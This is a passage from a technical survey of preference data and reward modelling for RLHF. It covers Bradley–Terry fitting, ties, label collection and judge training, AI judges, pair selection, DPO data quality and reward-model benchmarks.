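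When no scores can represent the data, training finds the closest Bradley–Terry distribution. This is the one with the lowest average KL divergence between the actual and predicted win rates, with each pair weighted by how often it appears in the data. In one simulation, Pukdee and colleagues trained on data that fitted the Bradley–Terry model and on altered data with the same closest fit. The learned scores approached the same target in both cases, but with 131,072 comparisons, the average error in the predicted win rates was 2.8 percentage points on the data that fitted the model and 6.6 on the altered data.

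The weighting can decide the ranking. In the cycle above, suppose four-fifths of the comparisons are between A and B, with the rest split evenly between the other two pairs. The best fit then predicts that A beats B 64% of the time and ranks the answers A, C, B. If the extra comparisons are between B and C instead, the ranking becomes B, A, C, even though people's preferences are the same.

Even when true scores exist, a model can learn them faster from some datasets than from others. Pukdee and colleagues identify two factors, the margin (the true gap between two answers' scores) and connectivity. A large margin helps because the learned order is right whenever the error in the estimated gap is smaller than the true gap. Connectivity measures how well the compared pairs constrain the scores of the answers the model will be tested on. If judges compare A only with B, and C only with D, the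 labels don't show how A compares with C unless the network can infer it through shared features.

To see whether this holds on real data, they trained simple reward models on 10,000 pairs from each of four datasets. They tested them all on prompts from UltraFeedback, one of the four datasets, with labels from a strong existing reward model.

| Training data | Average margin | Connectivity (× 10⁻⁴) | Accuracy |
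|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 10.8 | 3.3 | 74.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 10.5 | 0.9 | 74.8% |
| SHP | 8.8 | 15.1 | 78.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 11.3 | 9.0 | 82.2% |

SHP has the smallest margins but beats both safety-focused datasets, HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF, which fits the idea that connectivity matters. But four datasets are not many, and UltraFeedback may have come first because its training and test prompts are alike. PKU-SafeRLHF is also lower than HH-RLHF on both measures but no less accurate. The mathematical bound is firmer than this evidence, but it covers the worst case. In simulations, accuracy was reliably poor when connectivity was low but not always good when it was high.

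### When judges miss the difference

When judges split almost evenly between two answers, a reward model normally learns to give them nearly equal scores. Xing argues that this treats two different situations as the same. The answers may be about equally good, or one may be much better in a way that judges rarely notice, such as avoiding a subtle error.

Xing represents this by writing the log-odds of a choice as d + a × (true gap). The true gap is the difference a judge would see after considering everything relevant, a is the attention the pair receives, and d is a default tendency, such as favouring the answer on the left. If every pair receives the same attention and there are no defaults, the scores are only stretched or shrunk. If attention varies between pairs, the log-odds generally no longer sum to zero around loops.

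The fit can then get the ranking wrong even when the better answer wins most of the comparisons in every pair. In an example from Xing, A is the best answer, B is second and C is worst. Judges easily see that B is better than C and choose it 88% of the time. A's advantages are harder to spot, so A beats each of the others only 60% of the time. With 100 comparisons per pair, A wins about 120 times out of 200 and B wins about 128 times. Bradley–Terry ranks answers by total wins when judges compare all pairs equally often, so it ranks B first.

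Collecting more labels of the same kind does not solve this, because Xing proves that win rates alone cannot separate the true gap from attention and defaults. Even if a developer knew how much attention each pair received, halving that attention would roughly quadruple the labels needed to tell which answer is better. Labels that pass the loop test can still be biased. If judges always give some extra credit to a confident tone, that credit becomes part of each answer's score, and the loops still sum to zero.

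The theory is plausible, but there is little direct evidence for it. The cycles in the Chatbot Arena votes could come from mixing different users and prompts, as Xing acknowledges. The summarisation researchers agreed much more after discussion, which would fit either hidden differences or conformity. If Xing is right, giving judges more time or help with checking would improve matters more than hiring more judges.

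### Ties, degrees of preference and models that read both answers

Bradley–Terry has no outcome for a tie, such as a vote of "about the same". *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (2024) describes a common workaround in chatbot rankings, which is to count a tie as half a win for each side. Two older extensions give ties their own probability. In the Rao–Kupper model, a judge declares a tie when the difference they perceive is below a threshold. The Davidson model makes the chance of a tie proportional to the geometric mean of the two win probabilities, and keeps the Bradley–Terry odds among decisive votes. If both models are set so that equal answers tie half the time, and A's score is 1 higher than B's, A wins 48% and loses 11% of comparisons under Rao–Kupper, and wins 39% and loses 14% under Davidson.

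Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*, built both into DPO and tested them on translation and Reddit summaries. Adding near-tied pairs made ordinary DPO worse. It did not make the new versions worse, and it kept their policies closer to the reference model. But the researchers identified near-ties using automatic scores, so the experiments don't show how well the models fit ties that people declare.

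Many datasets also record whether the chosen answer was slightly or much better. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compares several ways to use these ratings. A margin loss subtracts a number from the score gap before applying σ, for example 3 for "significantly better" and 0 for "negligibly better". A scaled loss multiplies the usual loss by the strength of the preference. Soft labels treat the strength as a probability, such as 95% or 65%. When the model correctly scores the chosen answer 1 point higher on a pair with the strongest label, the margin loss is still 2.13, while the scaled loss is 0.94, according to *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024).

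Afsharrad and colleagues object that developers pick these numbers by hand. They divide the range of possible gaps into bands, one for each label, and learn the boundaries from the data. This method matched or outperformed the other losses across several benchmarks. It also helps with the typo problem, because repeated "slightly better" labels keep the gap within a middle band instead of widening it without limit.

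A pairwise model takes both answers as input and predicts which one a judge would choose, instead of giving each answer its own score. It can therefore represent cyclic preferences and let an answer's appeal depend on the answer it is compared with. However, comparing every pair among 16 candidates takes 120 runs instead of 16, and there may be no overall winner. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024) proposes a compromise that gives each answer a list of numbers instead of a single score. On data selected for cyclic preferences, this method predicted them almost perfectly, while Bradley–Terry did much worse.

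Reward models that read both answers together have only a small advantage on ordinary benchmarks. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* lists results for two 27B reward models from DeepSeek. The one that reads both answers averages 69.0 over four benchmarks, and the one that scores each answer alone averages 68.6. Developers can also use both kinds. In *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), single-answer scores guide the reinforcement learning, and the team uses a pairwise model as an additional check when evaluating the result.

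## Collecting comparisons: which answers, which judges, which question

To build a set of preference pairs, a developer chooses prompts, gets answers to them, decides what to ask about the answers, and finds judges. Training can't recover information that these choices leave out of the data.

### Prompts

Most of InstructGPT's prompts came from people trying out earlier versions of the model in the Playground, OpenAI's web page for experimenting with its models. Ouyang and colleagues used no prompts from customers who had built the models into products. They removed prompts that shared a long opening with another, took at most 200 from any one user and filtered the training prompts for personal information. Labellers wrote the prompts for the very first InstructGPT models, because people didn't often send instructions to ordinary GPT-3. They based some of these prompts on uses that people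 had described when joining the waiting list.

The resulting dataset was over 96% English. Labellers also skipped prompts whose task was very unclear, so the reward model probably learned little about when an assistant should ask for clarification.

The summarisation data were narrower still. The researchers kept only posts from an approved list of Reddit forums, and dropped long posts and posts on topics such as suicide. About two thirds of the remaining posts were about relationships. The trained policies nevertheless summarised news articles well.

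Newer datasets are designed to cover a planned mix of tasks and languages. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) has 40,476 samples, of which 46% are general, 22% involve code, 20% are multilingual and 12% concern STEM subjects. The samples cover 14 programming languages and 13 natural languages.

### Answers

The simplest plan is to sample answers from the model being trained, so that the labels cover mistakes it makes. Such on-policy data go out of date as the model changes. Off-policy answers, which come from older or other models, are easier to reuse and may be better than anything the current model writes. But Song (2026), in *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models*, warns that the model then trains on answers it is unlikely to produce.

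*Learning to summarize from human feedback* used comparisons of summaries from several sources. By the counts in its appendix, about 44% of the final reward models' training comparisons included the Reddit user's own summary, and about 23% included a summary from a policy already trained with reinforcement learning. Other summaries came from best-of-N sampling, which draws N answers from one model and keeps the one that a reward model scores highest. The comparisons included no summaries from the final policies, because the team needed the finished reward models to train those policies.

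Comparing only a narrow set of answers limits what a model can learn. Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025) prove in *What Matters in Data for DPO?* that a DPO training step doesn't change the probability of an excellent answer if that answer could never appear in the comparisons. This doesn't quite hold for real language models, because an update that favours one answer also affects similar ones, but no label directly trains the model to favour an answer that was never sampled.

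Showing a judge several answers at once saves reading time because she reads the prompt only once. Ziegler and colleagues' labellers chose the best of four answers, which shows that the winner beats each of the other three but not how those three rank. InstructGPT's labellers ranked all K answers, so each ranking gave K(K − 1)/2 pairs, or 6 pairs for four answers and 36 for nine.

Those 36 pairs contain much less information than 36 separate judgements. If there are no ties, the eight comparisons between neighbours in the ranking imply the other 28. A ranking also cannot contain a cycle, so it hides any inconsistency the labeller would have shown when judging pairs separately. When Ouyang and colleagues shuffled all the pairs into one dataset, the reward model overfitted in a single pass over the data, because each answer appeared in several pairs. They fixed this by putting all the pairs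 from one prompt into the same training step and averaging their losses. The reward model then processed each answer once instead of once per pair, and it predicted held-out labels much better.

### The question

Ziegler and colleagues first asked labellers to rate each answer from 1 to 10. Two good labellers often used the scale differently, so their ratings needed rescaling. When most ratings were 7 or 8, careless labellers could pass the quality checks with simple strategies. Labellers also adjusted their ratings to the new answers as the policy changed, so a 7 late in training did not mean the same as a 7 at the start. The team switched to asking labellers to pick the best answer instead.

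Asking how much better one answer is brings back some of these problems. The summarisation labellers used a nine-point scale to record how confident they were that one summary was better. They used the scale differently, so the researchers set a separate confidence threshold for each labeller, above which they expected the labeller's choices to match the researchers' 80% of the time. In *HelpSteer3-Preference*, annotators from one company tended to call answers "better" or "much better", while those from another more often chose "slightly better". The dataset's creators suspect the first company trained its annotators to judge more strongly. The second company handled only the multilingual data, so the difference could also come from the material. Either way, a model trained with a loss that uses preference strength may partly learn which company supplied the label.

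A single choice also doesn't show why the labeller made it. In one post from the summarisation data, a woman whose mother left when she was 14 worries that she will cry while trying on wedding dresses and offend her future mother-in-law. One summary says she doubts her bridal party and whether to try on dresses at all. The other says only that she will cry and offend her mother-in-law. The researchers considered the first inaccurate, and the second accurate but missing the essence of the post. Four labellers chose the first and three chose the second. If they had judged accuracy and coverage separately, they might have agreed on both and differed only over which mattered more.

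Separate criteria need careful wording too. To evaluate finished models, the summarisation team asked labellers to mark accuracy, coverage, coherence and overall quality from 1 to 7, and told them that even a tiny unsupported claim capped the accuracy mark at 5. Ouyang and colleagues asked for an overall mark and yes-or-no answers to questions such as whether the model had made something up. They replaced a question about whether an answer was "potentially harmful" with narrower ones, such as whether it contained violent content, because labellers had to speculate about how someone would use the answer.

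Judges also need to know which criterion takes priority when two conflict. Ouyang and colleagues prioritised helpfulness while collecting training data. In the final evaluations, they told labellers to put truthfulness and harmlessness first, because these mattered most to the researchers. The reward model was therefore trained on a somewhat different standard from the one used in the final evaluations.

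Writing can help people judge more carefully. Before the summarisation labellers saw a post, they read each summary and wrote down what they took it to mean. This exposed ambiguities they might have missed after reading the post. Ziegler and colleagues suggested asking labellers to describe or correct a summary's problems instead of comparing summaries. People who disagree about which flaw is worst may still agree that each flaw is real.

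### Training the judges

Ziegler and colleagues obtained their labels through the company Scale AI, which they gave brief instructions and about 100 example comparisons. Scale AI had a few trusted labellers answer test questions, mixed those questions into the real work and removed freelancers who did badly on them. The instructions for summaries penalised invented information but did not mention copying.

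Afterwards, the researchers checked a sample of the choices among four Reddit summaries. Two labellers picked the same summary 46% of the time, two researchers 61%, and a labeller and a researcher 38%. The margins of error are a few points, so this is only suggestive. But labellers who shared a shortcut would produce this pattern, and test questions cannot detect a shortcut that the trusted labellers also use.

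Collecting labels while the policy was training made quality control harder. Answers had to come back quickly, and by the time the company identified a poor labeller, some of that person's work might already have gone into the reward model. In one training run, a bug reversed the signs of both the reward and the KL penalty. Because labellers had been told to give sexually explicit text very low ratings, the model learned to write only that kind of text. The researchers were asleep and found out when the run had finished. They suggested that any labeller should be able to stop a run.

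For *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, the researchers switched to collecting labels in large batches between training runs and to supervising the labellers closely. They first compared many summaries themselves, discussed their disagreements with a few labellers and then wrote the instructions. During paid training, new labellers sometimes learned immediately which summary the researchers had chosen and why. Only those who were fast enough and agreed often enough with the researchers stayed on.

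The researchers continued to monitor labellers after that. Each labeller spent 10–20% of her time on questions that others also answered, and the researchers discussed disagreements in office hours and occasional video calls. Most batches also included comparisons between the supervised model's summaries and human-written ones. A change in how often labellers preferred each source would have been a sign that their standards were drifting, but the rate stayed roughly constant.

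The two groups of labellers seem to have learned different standards. Ziegler's labellers preferred the first three sentences of a Reddit post to the author's own summary 97% of the time, whereas similar copying baselines did poorly with the later team's labellers. Better instructions and feedback are the most likely explanation for the difference, but the comparison is not controlled, because the later team also filtered its data, and it cannot separate the effect of batching from that of better training.

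A surprising preference can be justified, however. On news articles, the later team's labellers also preferred the first three sentences to the reference summaries. The researchers examined 20 cases where the two ratings differed by at least three points, and mostly agreed with the labellers. Thirteen of the reference summaries left out a key point, and ten contained information not in the article. The reference summaries were probably "highlights" from news sites, often written for readers who had already seen the headline.

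In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021), a second labeller often reviewed the first one's work in detail, and the first could reply. Ouyang and colleagues screened prospective labellers for how well they recognised harmful answers and how sensitive they were to the preferences of different demographic groups.

Training labellers to agree doesn't make them representative. Of the 21 summarisation labellers who answered a voluntary survey, 45% were American and 30% Filipino. Agreement checks may also miss the effects of shared working conditions. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that prolonged stress could change what labellers reward. For example, someone who spends part of the week moderating distressing content might judge ordinary answers differently. If many labellers shifted in the same direction, adding more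 of them would not cancel the bias. The paper includes a plan for testing this hypothesis, but there is no direct evidence yet that the effect occurs in preference data.

### Experts and AI judges

Crowdworkers may be unable to tell whether a program works or whether an answer in a foreign language sounds natural. *HelpSteer3-Preference* therefore used specialists for its technical and multilingual subsets. Specialists' labels cost more, and expertise helps mainly where judges share a standard.

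Many developers now use language models as judges instead of people. According to Song, this is partly for cost and partly because people often disagree too much about complex reasoning and coding to give a clear training signal. AI judges have consistent biases of their own, and tend to favour answers from their own model family, longer answers and whichever answer comes first. To reduce these biases, developers can use a judge from another family, adjust for length, or ask for each judgement twice, reversing the order of the answers the second time. Combining several different judges can average out their individual biases, but not a bias they all share.

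Training on a weak AI judge's labels can make a model less accurate. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) trained small language models on labels from several automatic judges. With DeBERTa, the weakest judge, some trained models won over 90% of comparisons against their starting model when DeBERTa itself did the judging, but their average accuracy on standard benchmarks fell by more than 10 points. Stronger judges generally led to lower win rates and smaller drops in accuracy.

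This experiment compares AI judges with each other rather than with people, so it doesn't show when an AI label can replace a human one. The biases do suggest that a developer could send people the pairs on which the AI judge changes its verdict when the order is reversed. This would catch unstable judgements but not a consistent preference for longer answers, so people should also label a random sample of the pairs on which the verdict stays the same. On contested questions, even an AI judge that always matched the majority would leave out everyone else's view.

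### Which pairs are worth labelling

Generating answers is usually much cheaper than paying people to compare them, so a developer can generate many and have people label only the most useful pairs. Researchers don't agree on which pairs those are. Song describes some methods that keep pairs with a clear winner and others that select cases where the model is uncertain.

Han, Goyal and Ma (2026), in *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?*, derive a rule for a first batch of labels, which a developer has to select before seeing any preferences. They show that, with enough labels, the gap between the DPO-trained policy and the best possible one is at most proportional to

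tr(I Σ⁺) / n,

where n is the number of labels. The matrix Σ describes how well the chosen pairs constrain each direction in which the model can change, and Σ⁺ is its inverse, ignoring directions that no comparison can reveal. I describes how much an error in each direction would alter the policy, and tr adds up the results. No method of estimating the policy can do better than a bound of the same form.

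Suppose a model has only two adjustable qualities, tone and coverage, and errors in tone matter four times as much. If the developer uses a share s of the labels on pairs that differ only in tone, and the rest on pairs that differ only in coverage, the quantity to minimise is 4/s + 1/(1 − s). An even split gives 10. Using two thirds of the labels on tone gives 9, so the developer needs 10% fewer labels for the same expected quality. Putting all the labels on tone would make the expression infinite, because coverage would remain unknown.

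The ideal selection depends on the policy that training is supposed to find, but Han and colleagues prove that the reference model is a good substitute if it is close to that policy. In simulations with 16 candidate answers to each of 200 prompts, their method left a gap 4–44% smaller than Dope, an earlier design method, and 58–61% smaller than ActiveDPO restricted to one batch. When they trained GPT-2-large to write positive film reviews with 175 comparisons, selected pairs gave a better trade-off between reward and KL divergence than arbitrary ones. Selection also helped when they trained Pythia-2.8B on 50% or 60% of a pool of 160,800 dialogue pairs, with GPT-4.1 as the judge. These models are small and old, and the theory assumes conditions that real language models only roughly meet.

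A common shortcut is to sample N answers, find the best one and pair it with either the worst or a random one from the rest. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data*, find that increasing N has opposite effects on the two factors from their earlier work. It widens the margins but reduces connectivity, because the same few excellent answers keep winning and the middling ones are rarely compared with each other.

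In their simulations, a larger N was better when there were few preference pairs. With 8,192 or more pairs, N = 2 did at least as well as larger values, and at 131,072 pairs it was up to 10 percentage points more accurate than N = 8. On UltraFeedback prompts, 2,048 pairs with N = 16 gave the same reward-model accuracy as 8,192 pairs with N = 2, but the latter needed half as many generated answers. On these prompts, accuracy with N = 2 eventually matched accuracy with larger values but never exceeded it.

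Pukdee and colleagues conclude that developers should use a larger N when labels are scarce, but this depends on how one counts labels. A knockout tournament takes N − 1 comparisons to find the best of N answers. They put it at about log₂ N, which is the number of rounds. Finding the best of 16 answers for 2,048 prompts would take 30,720 human comparisons, compared with 8,192 for the N = 2 dataset of equal accuracy. A large N saves human effort only if people can pick out the best answer quickly, as they might with images. In the UltraFeedback experiment, an existing reward model picked the best answers, so this took no human effort.

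Pukdee and colleagues recommend sampling many candidate answers whose quality falls between the two kinds that the reward model must tell apart. On safety data, oversampling low-scoring answers improved accuracy the most, and oversampling high-scoring ones clearly hurt it.

Oh and colleagues tested selection during online training, where the current policy keeps generating new answers. Their active method chose the prompts on which the policy was most uncertain, then the pairs with the largest gap in DPO's implied scores. The method did not consistently achieve a higher win rate than choosing pairs at random on harmlessness, helpfulness and instruction-following data, and each round of selection and training took about 20 times as long.

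Active selection did help one fragile model, Gemma-2B. When Oh and colleagues trained it for harmlessness with random pairs, its average benchmark score fell by 9.6 points under one judge and 12.4 under another, and results varied widely between runs. With active selection, the changes stayed below half a point. The team tested only one selection method, on models with at most 7B parameters.

These results conflict less than the papers' titles suggest. Han and colleagues choose a varied set of pairs before training, whereas Oh and colleagues choose individual pairs during training, using the model's uncertainty and scores. When the implied gap between two answers is large, the model already strongly favors one of them, so the label adds little information unless the judge prefers the other. Pukdee and colleagues measure the accuracy of a reward model, not the quality of a policy. Nobody has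 shown that Han and colleagues' method beats random selection in the online setting.

The best way to select pairs also depends on the cost of labels. If a program supplies labels almost for free, labeling extra random pairs makes more sense than spending 20 times as long choosing them. Choosing the first batch carefully could be worthwhile when each label needs an expert, even if the saving is modest. Random selection seems the best default for online training with AI judges, and a more elaborate method should have to outperform it at the same total cost.

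### A good answer or a large gap

In most preference datasets, better chosen answers also mean a larger quality gap between chosen and rejected answers, so it is hard to tell which of the two helps. Pan and colleagues tested the two separately. DPO's results improved consistently when they improved the chosen answers and kept the rejected ones fixed, but changed little when they varied only the quality of the rejected answers. Better chosen answers also helped when the gap stayed the same size.

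Their theory offers an explanation. If the chosen and rejected answers to a prompt come from independent distributions π_w and π_l, the policy that minimises the DPO loss is

π(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) × (π_w(y | x) / π_l(y | x))^(1/β),

where π_ref is the reference model and ∝ means "proportional to". If the rejected answers come from the reference model and β is 1, this is simply the distribution of chosen answers. Changing the rejected answers has little effect if it only changes how often they include things that chosen answers almost never contain.

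Pan and colleagues infer that one can't reasonably expect a model to become much better than its chosen answers, but their formula allows more improvement when β is small. Suppose the reference model's answers and the rejected answers are both 50% poor, 40% decent and 10% excellent, while the chosen answers are 20% poor, 50% decent and 30% excellent. With β = 1, the ideal policy copies the chosen mix. With β = 0.5, 56% of its answers are excellent, and with β = 0.1, more than 99% are. A smaller β amplifies the difference between the chosen and rejected mixes, but the policy still can't give a kind of answer that the reference model never gives.

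Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025), in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, found this kind of improvement in practice. They removed every UltraFeedback answer written by a model about as good as Llama 3.2 3B or better. They then trained two Llama models on the remaining data, either by supervised fine-tuning on the chosen answers or by DPO on the pairs. The table gives average scores on eight benchmarks.

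| Model | Before training | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 57.8 | 54.0 | 59.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 63.9 | 56.1 | 64.5 |

Training both Llama models to imitate weaker models made them worse, but training them to prefer weak answers to even weaker ones made them slightly better. In another test, the 8B model was trained with DPO to prefer its own answers to the 3B model's, and its average score rose from 63.9 to 64.3. Reversing the labels lowered the average to 63.2, so the gain did not come simply from DPO training.

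The differences are small, but the approach also worked at a larger scale. Tülu 3, a leading open training recipe, collects answers from many strong models and has GPT-4o score them, at a cost of about $10,000. Geng and colleagues started from the same supervised model and prompts but used no judge, always preferring a 3B model's answer to that of a 1.5B model from the same family. The result matched Tülu 3 on 11 benchmarks. They found that the chosen answers could be worse than the trained model's own, as long as they weren't much worse. Above that level, the difference in quality between the chosen and rejected answers mattered most.

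This contradicts Pan and colleagues' finding that the quality of the rejected answers hardly mattered. The two teams varied quality in different ways and over different ranges, which may explain the disagreement. They agree that a model learns nothing when the chosen and rejected answers have identical distributions. A developer who can get excellent answers should use them as the chosen ones, and one who can't may still gain from pairs of mediocre answers if one answer in each pair is reliably better.

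The paired answers must differ in the quality the developer wants, because training will exaggerate any consistent difference between them. Geng and colleagues also trained Llama 3.2 3B to prefer answers with three bold section headings to answers with two. Before this training, the model wrote about six headings per answer. Supervised fine-tuning on the three-heading answers reduced this to about four, but DPO raised it to 81, with nearly every word its own heading.

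## Training and testing the reward model

A reward model usually starts as a copy of the supervised fine-tuned model with a new final layer. This layer outputs a single number, a weighted sum of the values in the network's internal representation of the text. Its weights start out random, and training on preference pairs adjusts them along with the rest of the network.

The reward model outputs a number at every token, but developers use only the one at the end of the answer, where the model has processed the whole text. In an example from *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, a summary's first token gets −4.87 and its end-of-text token gets 0.65, so the summary's score is 0.65. The training loss never applies to the earlier numbers, which are almost always negative. An answer that stops before producing an end-of-text token therefore has no valid score.

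The reproduction's researchers trained each reward model with the Bradley–Terry loss in a single pass over 92,858 pairs. They then set a constant in the final layer so that human-written summaries scored zero on average, as in the 2020 study. Ouyang and colleagues did the same with the answers their labellers had written. A developer can then read a positive score as better than the average human-written answer.

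InstructGPT's rankings required a change to this routine. Ouyang and colleagues kept all the pairs from one prompt in the same training step to prevent overfitting. With nine ranked answers, each answer appears in eight pairs, so shuffling the pairs would have used the same answer in eight separate updates. Averaging the loss over a prompt's pairs also gives a prompt with nine answers the same weight as a prompt with four.

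Developers usually make only one pass over the data, also to avoid overfitting. In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) trained many reward models to test this and other choices. Eight of their 18 best models were trained for two passes, so the one-pass limit is worth testing on each new dataset.

Changing the loss has a less reliable effect. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) compared 27B reward models derived from Google's Gemma 2. The original, Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B-v0.2, had the best average across benchmarks, ahead of every variant with a modified loss. Liu and colleagues limit this conclusion to that series. Afsharrad and colleagues got improvements from a modified loss, but they had graded labels to learn from, so the two results may not conflict.

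### More data and larger models

The best-known scaling results come from *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), which trained seven reward models, with 160 million to 13 billion parameters, on between 8,000 and 64,000 comparisons. Doubling the data raised accuracy on held-out pairs by about 1.1 percentage points, and doubling the model's size raised it by about 1.8. At those rates, going from 8,000 to 64,000 comparisons adds about 3 points, and going from the smallest model to the largest adds about 11. The 6.7B model trained on all the data was nearly as accurate as a single human.

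Size had a similar effect in the later reproduction. Its reward models matched labellers' choices 62.8% of the time with 1B parameters, 66.9% with 2.8B and 68.9% with 6.9B, a gain of about 2 percentage points per doubling in size. But Malik and colleagues found that 7B reward models based on Qwen 2.5, which is strong at maths, judged maths answers better than 70B ones based on Llama 3.1. Ouyang and colleagues used a 6B reward model even for their 175B policy, partly to save compute and partly because training a 175B reward model could be unstable.

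A reward model's measured accuracy has a ceiling well below 100% because the test labels contain errors. If labellers agree with each other 72% of the time and each is right on 83% of pairs, even a perfect reward model would match only 83% of their votes. Accuracy also depends heavily on which pairs are in the test. The reproduction's 1B model scored 50.8% on one batch of the 2020 comparisons and 77.1% on another.

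Labellers' confidence explains part of this variation. On the nine-point confidence scale, the 6.9B model's accuracy was 79.5% where labellers had entered 1, about 58% at 4 and 6, and 76.5% at 9. Both 1 and 9 probably express certainty, each in favour of a different summary, since the accuracies are nearly symmetrical around the middle and the results include no pairs with a 5. If so, the reward model does well when labellers are sure and only a little better than chance when they are not. The reproduction's researchers instead treat 1 as very low confidence and find the high accuracy there surprising.

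More preference data improves a reward model only if the labels are good. Liu and colleagues gathered 40 million public preference pairs and kept 26 million after human and automatic checks. In an experiment with an early version of the collection, adding 12 million unchecked pairs to a small starting set did not improve the model. Adding checked pairs kept raising accuracy, and about 290,000 of them were enough for an 8B-parameter reward model to beat the best earlier open model, which had 70B parameters.

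They also tested what makes human checking effective. The starting model averaged 71.0 on their benchmarks. Adding pairs that annotators had checked by reading only the conversation and the two answers raised this to 71.4. When annotators also had guidelines for each pair, the average was 72.1, and when they could use search engines, run code and consult other AI models, it was 74.2. Scores for the three sets of pairs could differ by up to 0.6 points for other reasons, so reading alone may not have helped. The larger gain from tools supports Xing's argument that judges often miss real differences, and that helping them check may do more than adding judges.

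### Tests with edited summaries

The 2020 team also tested its reward models on pairs that differed in a controlled way, because accuracy on ordinary pairs doesn't show which differences a model responds to. These pairs included summaries such as the ones with swapped roles and those that labellers had improved with small edits. The 6.7B model scored the improved version higher 82.8% of the time and the 1.3B model 79.4%, while people preferred it 84.1% of the time. The larger model was nearly as sensitive to small improvements as people were, except when the edit made the summary shorter.

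The reward model also worked on news articles, although it was trained only on Reddit posts. It matched labellers' preferences in 66.5% of news comparisons, almost as often as labellers agreed with each other.

The reward model was less accurate on pairs of summaries by the trained policy, agreeing with labellers on only 62% of them. ROUGE, an older automatic measure that counts words shared with a reference summary, was no better than chance on these pairs. Two summaries from a well-trained policy may both be good, whereas an edited summary has a specific fault or improvement to detect. Reinforcement learning therefore relies on the reward model for some of the comparisons that are hardest for it.

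### What reward models memorise

A reward model can also score well by learning quirks of its dataset. To look for these, *What do Reward Models Memorize?* (Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova, 2026) measured how much better a model predicts a person's choice when that choice was in its training data. The researchers trained the same 1B reward model on 25 subsets of the data, including each pair in 20 of them and leaving it out of five. If the model gives the person's choice a probability of 0.9 after training on that pair and 0.4 otherwise, the pair's memorisation score is 0.5.

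The study used two datasets, PRISM and Community. PRISM's answers came from 21 chatbots, and the strongest predictor of whether a comparison was memorised was which chatbots had written the two answers. The reward models had learned to favour the style of popular chatbots and had to memorise the cases in which a less popular one won. They also tended to favour answers that complied with the request, and had to memorise cases in which people preferred a refusal.

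In Community, memorisation was high for participants with at most a secondary education. Nearly all of them had joined in a separate recruitment round, though their English and choice of topics did not differ from those of other participants. Such shortcuts would raise a model's score on a benchmark drawn from the same people and chatbots as its training data, so Verhoeven and colleagues suggest training without some chatbots or groups of users and then testing on those.

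The reward models also memorised pairs more when people strongly preferred one response than when the two were close. Verhoeven and colleagues consider this wasteful, because the model mostly lowers its loss by widening score gaps that already have the right sign. In PRISM, the training loss took the strength of preference into account, which could explain part of the effect. But the same pattern appeared in Community, where the loss did not use preference strength.

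The researchers suggest that an ideal reward model would memorise the difficult and controversial pairs instead. This makes sense when the errors are subtle and participants share a standard for judging them. But on a controversial question, memorising one participant's vote does little to predict what the next participant will prefer. The researchers acknowledge that five runs without each pair give noisy estimates, and that the analysis finds associations rather than causes. A smaller test with a larger model led to the same conclusions.

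### Judges that reason before they score

*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) argues that ordinary reward models rely on surface features because they cannot reason. If most preferred answers in a dataset are detailed and polite, a model trained on it may reward those qualities even where they are irrelevant.

*RightDiff* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of trained reward model. A scalar reward model, the kind described so far, gives each answer a score directly. A generative reward model first writes an assessment and then gives a verdict. Developers can also prompt a general-purpose language model to act as a judge without further training. When they need a number, they can use the log probability the judge assigns to its verdict, such as the token "A", as *Reward Auditor* (2025) explains.

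Researchers compare reward models on benchmarks that record which answer is better. *RewardBench* (2024) introduced the usual format, a prompt with one chosen and one rejected answer. By 2025 the best models scored above 90% on it. *RewardBench 2* is harder because the model has to pick the one good answer out of four, so random guessing scores 25%. Leading models scored at least 20 points lower on it than on the original. Most of its 1,865 prompts were written by chatbot users and had not been released before. The prompts cover factual accuracy, maths, safety, staying on topic and precise instructions such as "Answer without the letter u". A sixth category contains questions with several right answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow.

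| Model | Type | *RewardBench 2* average | Precise instructions | Maths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2, 8B | Scalar | 84.1 | 66.3 | 77.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Prompted judge | 79.5 | 61.9 | 89.8 |
| INF-ORM, 70B | Scalar | 76.5 | 41.9 | 69.9 |
| Claude Opus 4 | Prompted judge | 76.5 | 41.9 | 74.9 |

The small Skywork model, which Liu and colleagues trained with the plain Bradley–Terry loss, came first overall but was well behind Gemini at maths. Their results were similarly split on JudgeBench, a set of difficult pairs with objectively correct labels. OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini, at its highest effort setting, averaged 86.2% and the Skywork model 80.0%. On coding, o3-mini scored 100% and Skywork 78.6%, but on knowledge questions Skywork led by 76.6% to 67.5%. Written reasoning seems to help most when the judge can work out or check the answer. The general-purpose judges tested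 date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may do better in every category.

Reasoning does not necessarily make a small judge better. *Think Twice* (2025) reports that JudgeLRM-7B, a small reasoning reward model, averaged 64.3 across three benchmarks, below even the weaker scalar models. Performance also depends on what the judge is rewarded for during training. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (2026) finds that rewarding a judge only for correct verdicts did not teach it to assess code reliably. When rewarded only for the quality of its reasons, the judge gave verdicts that contradicted its own reasoning. Rewarding both improved results on JudgeBench by more than 7%.

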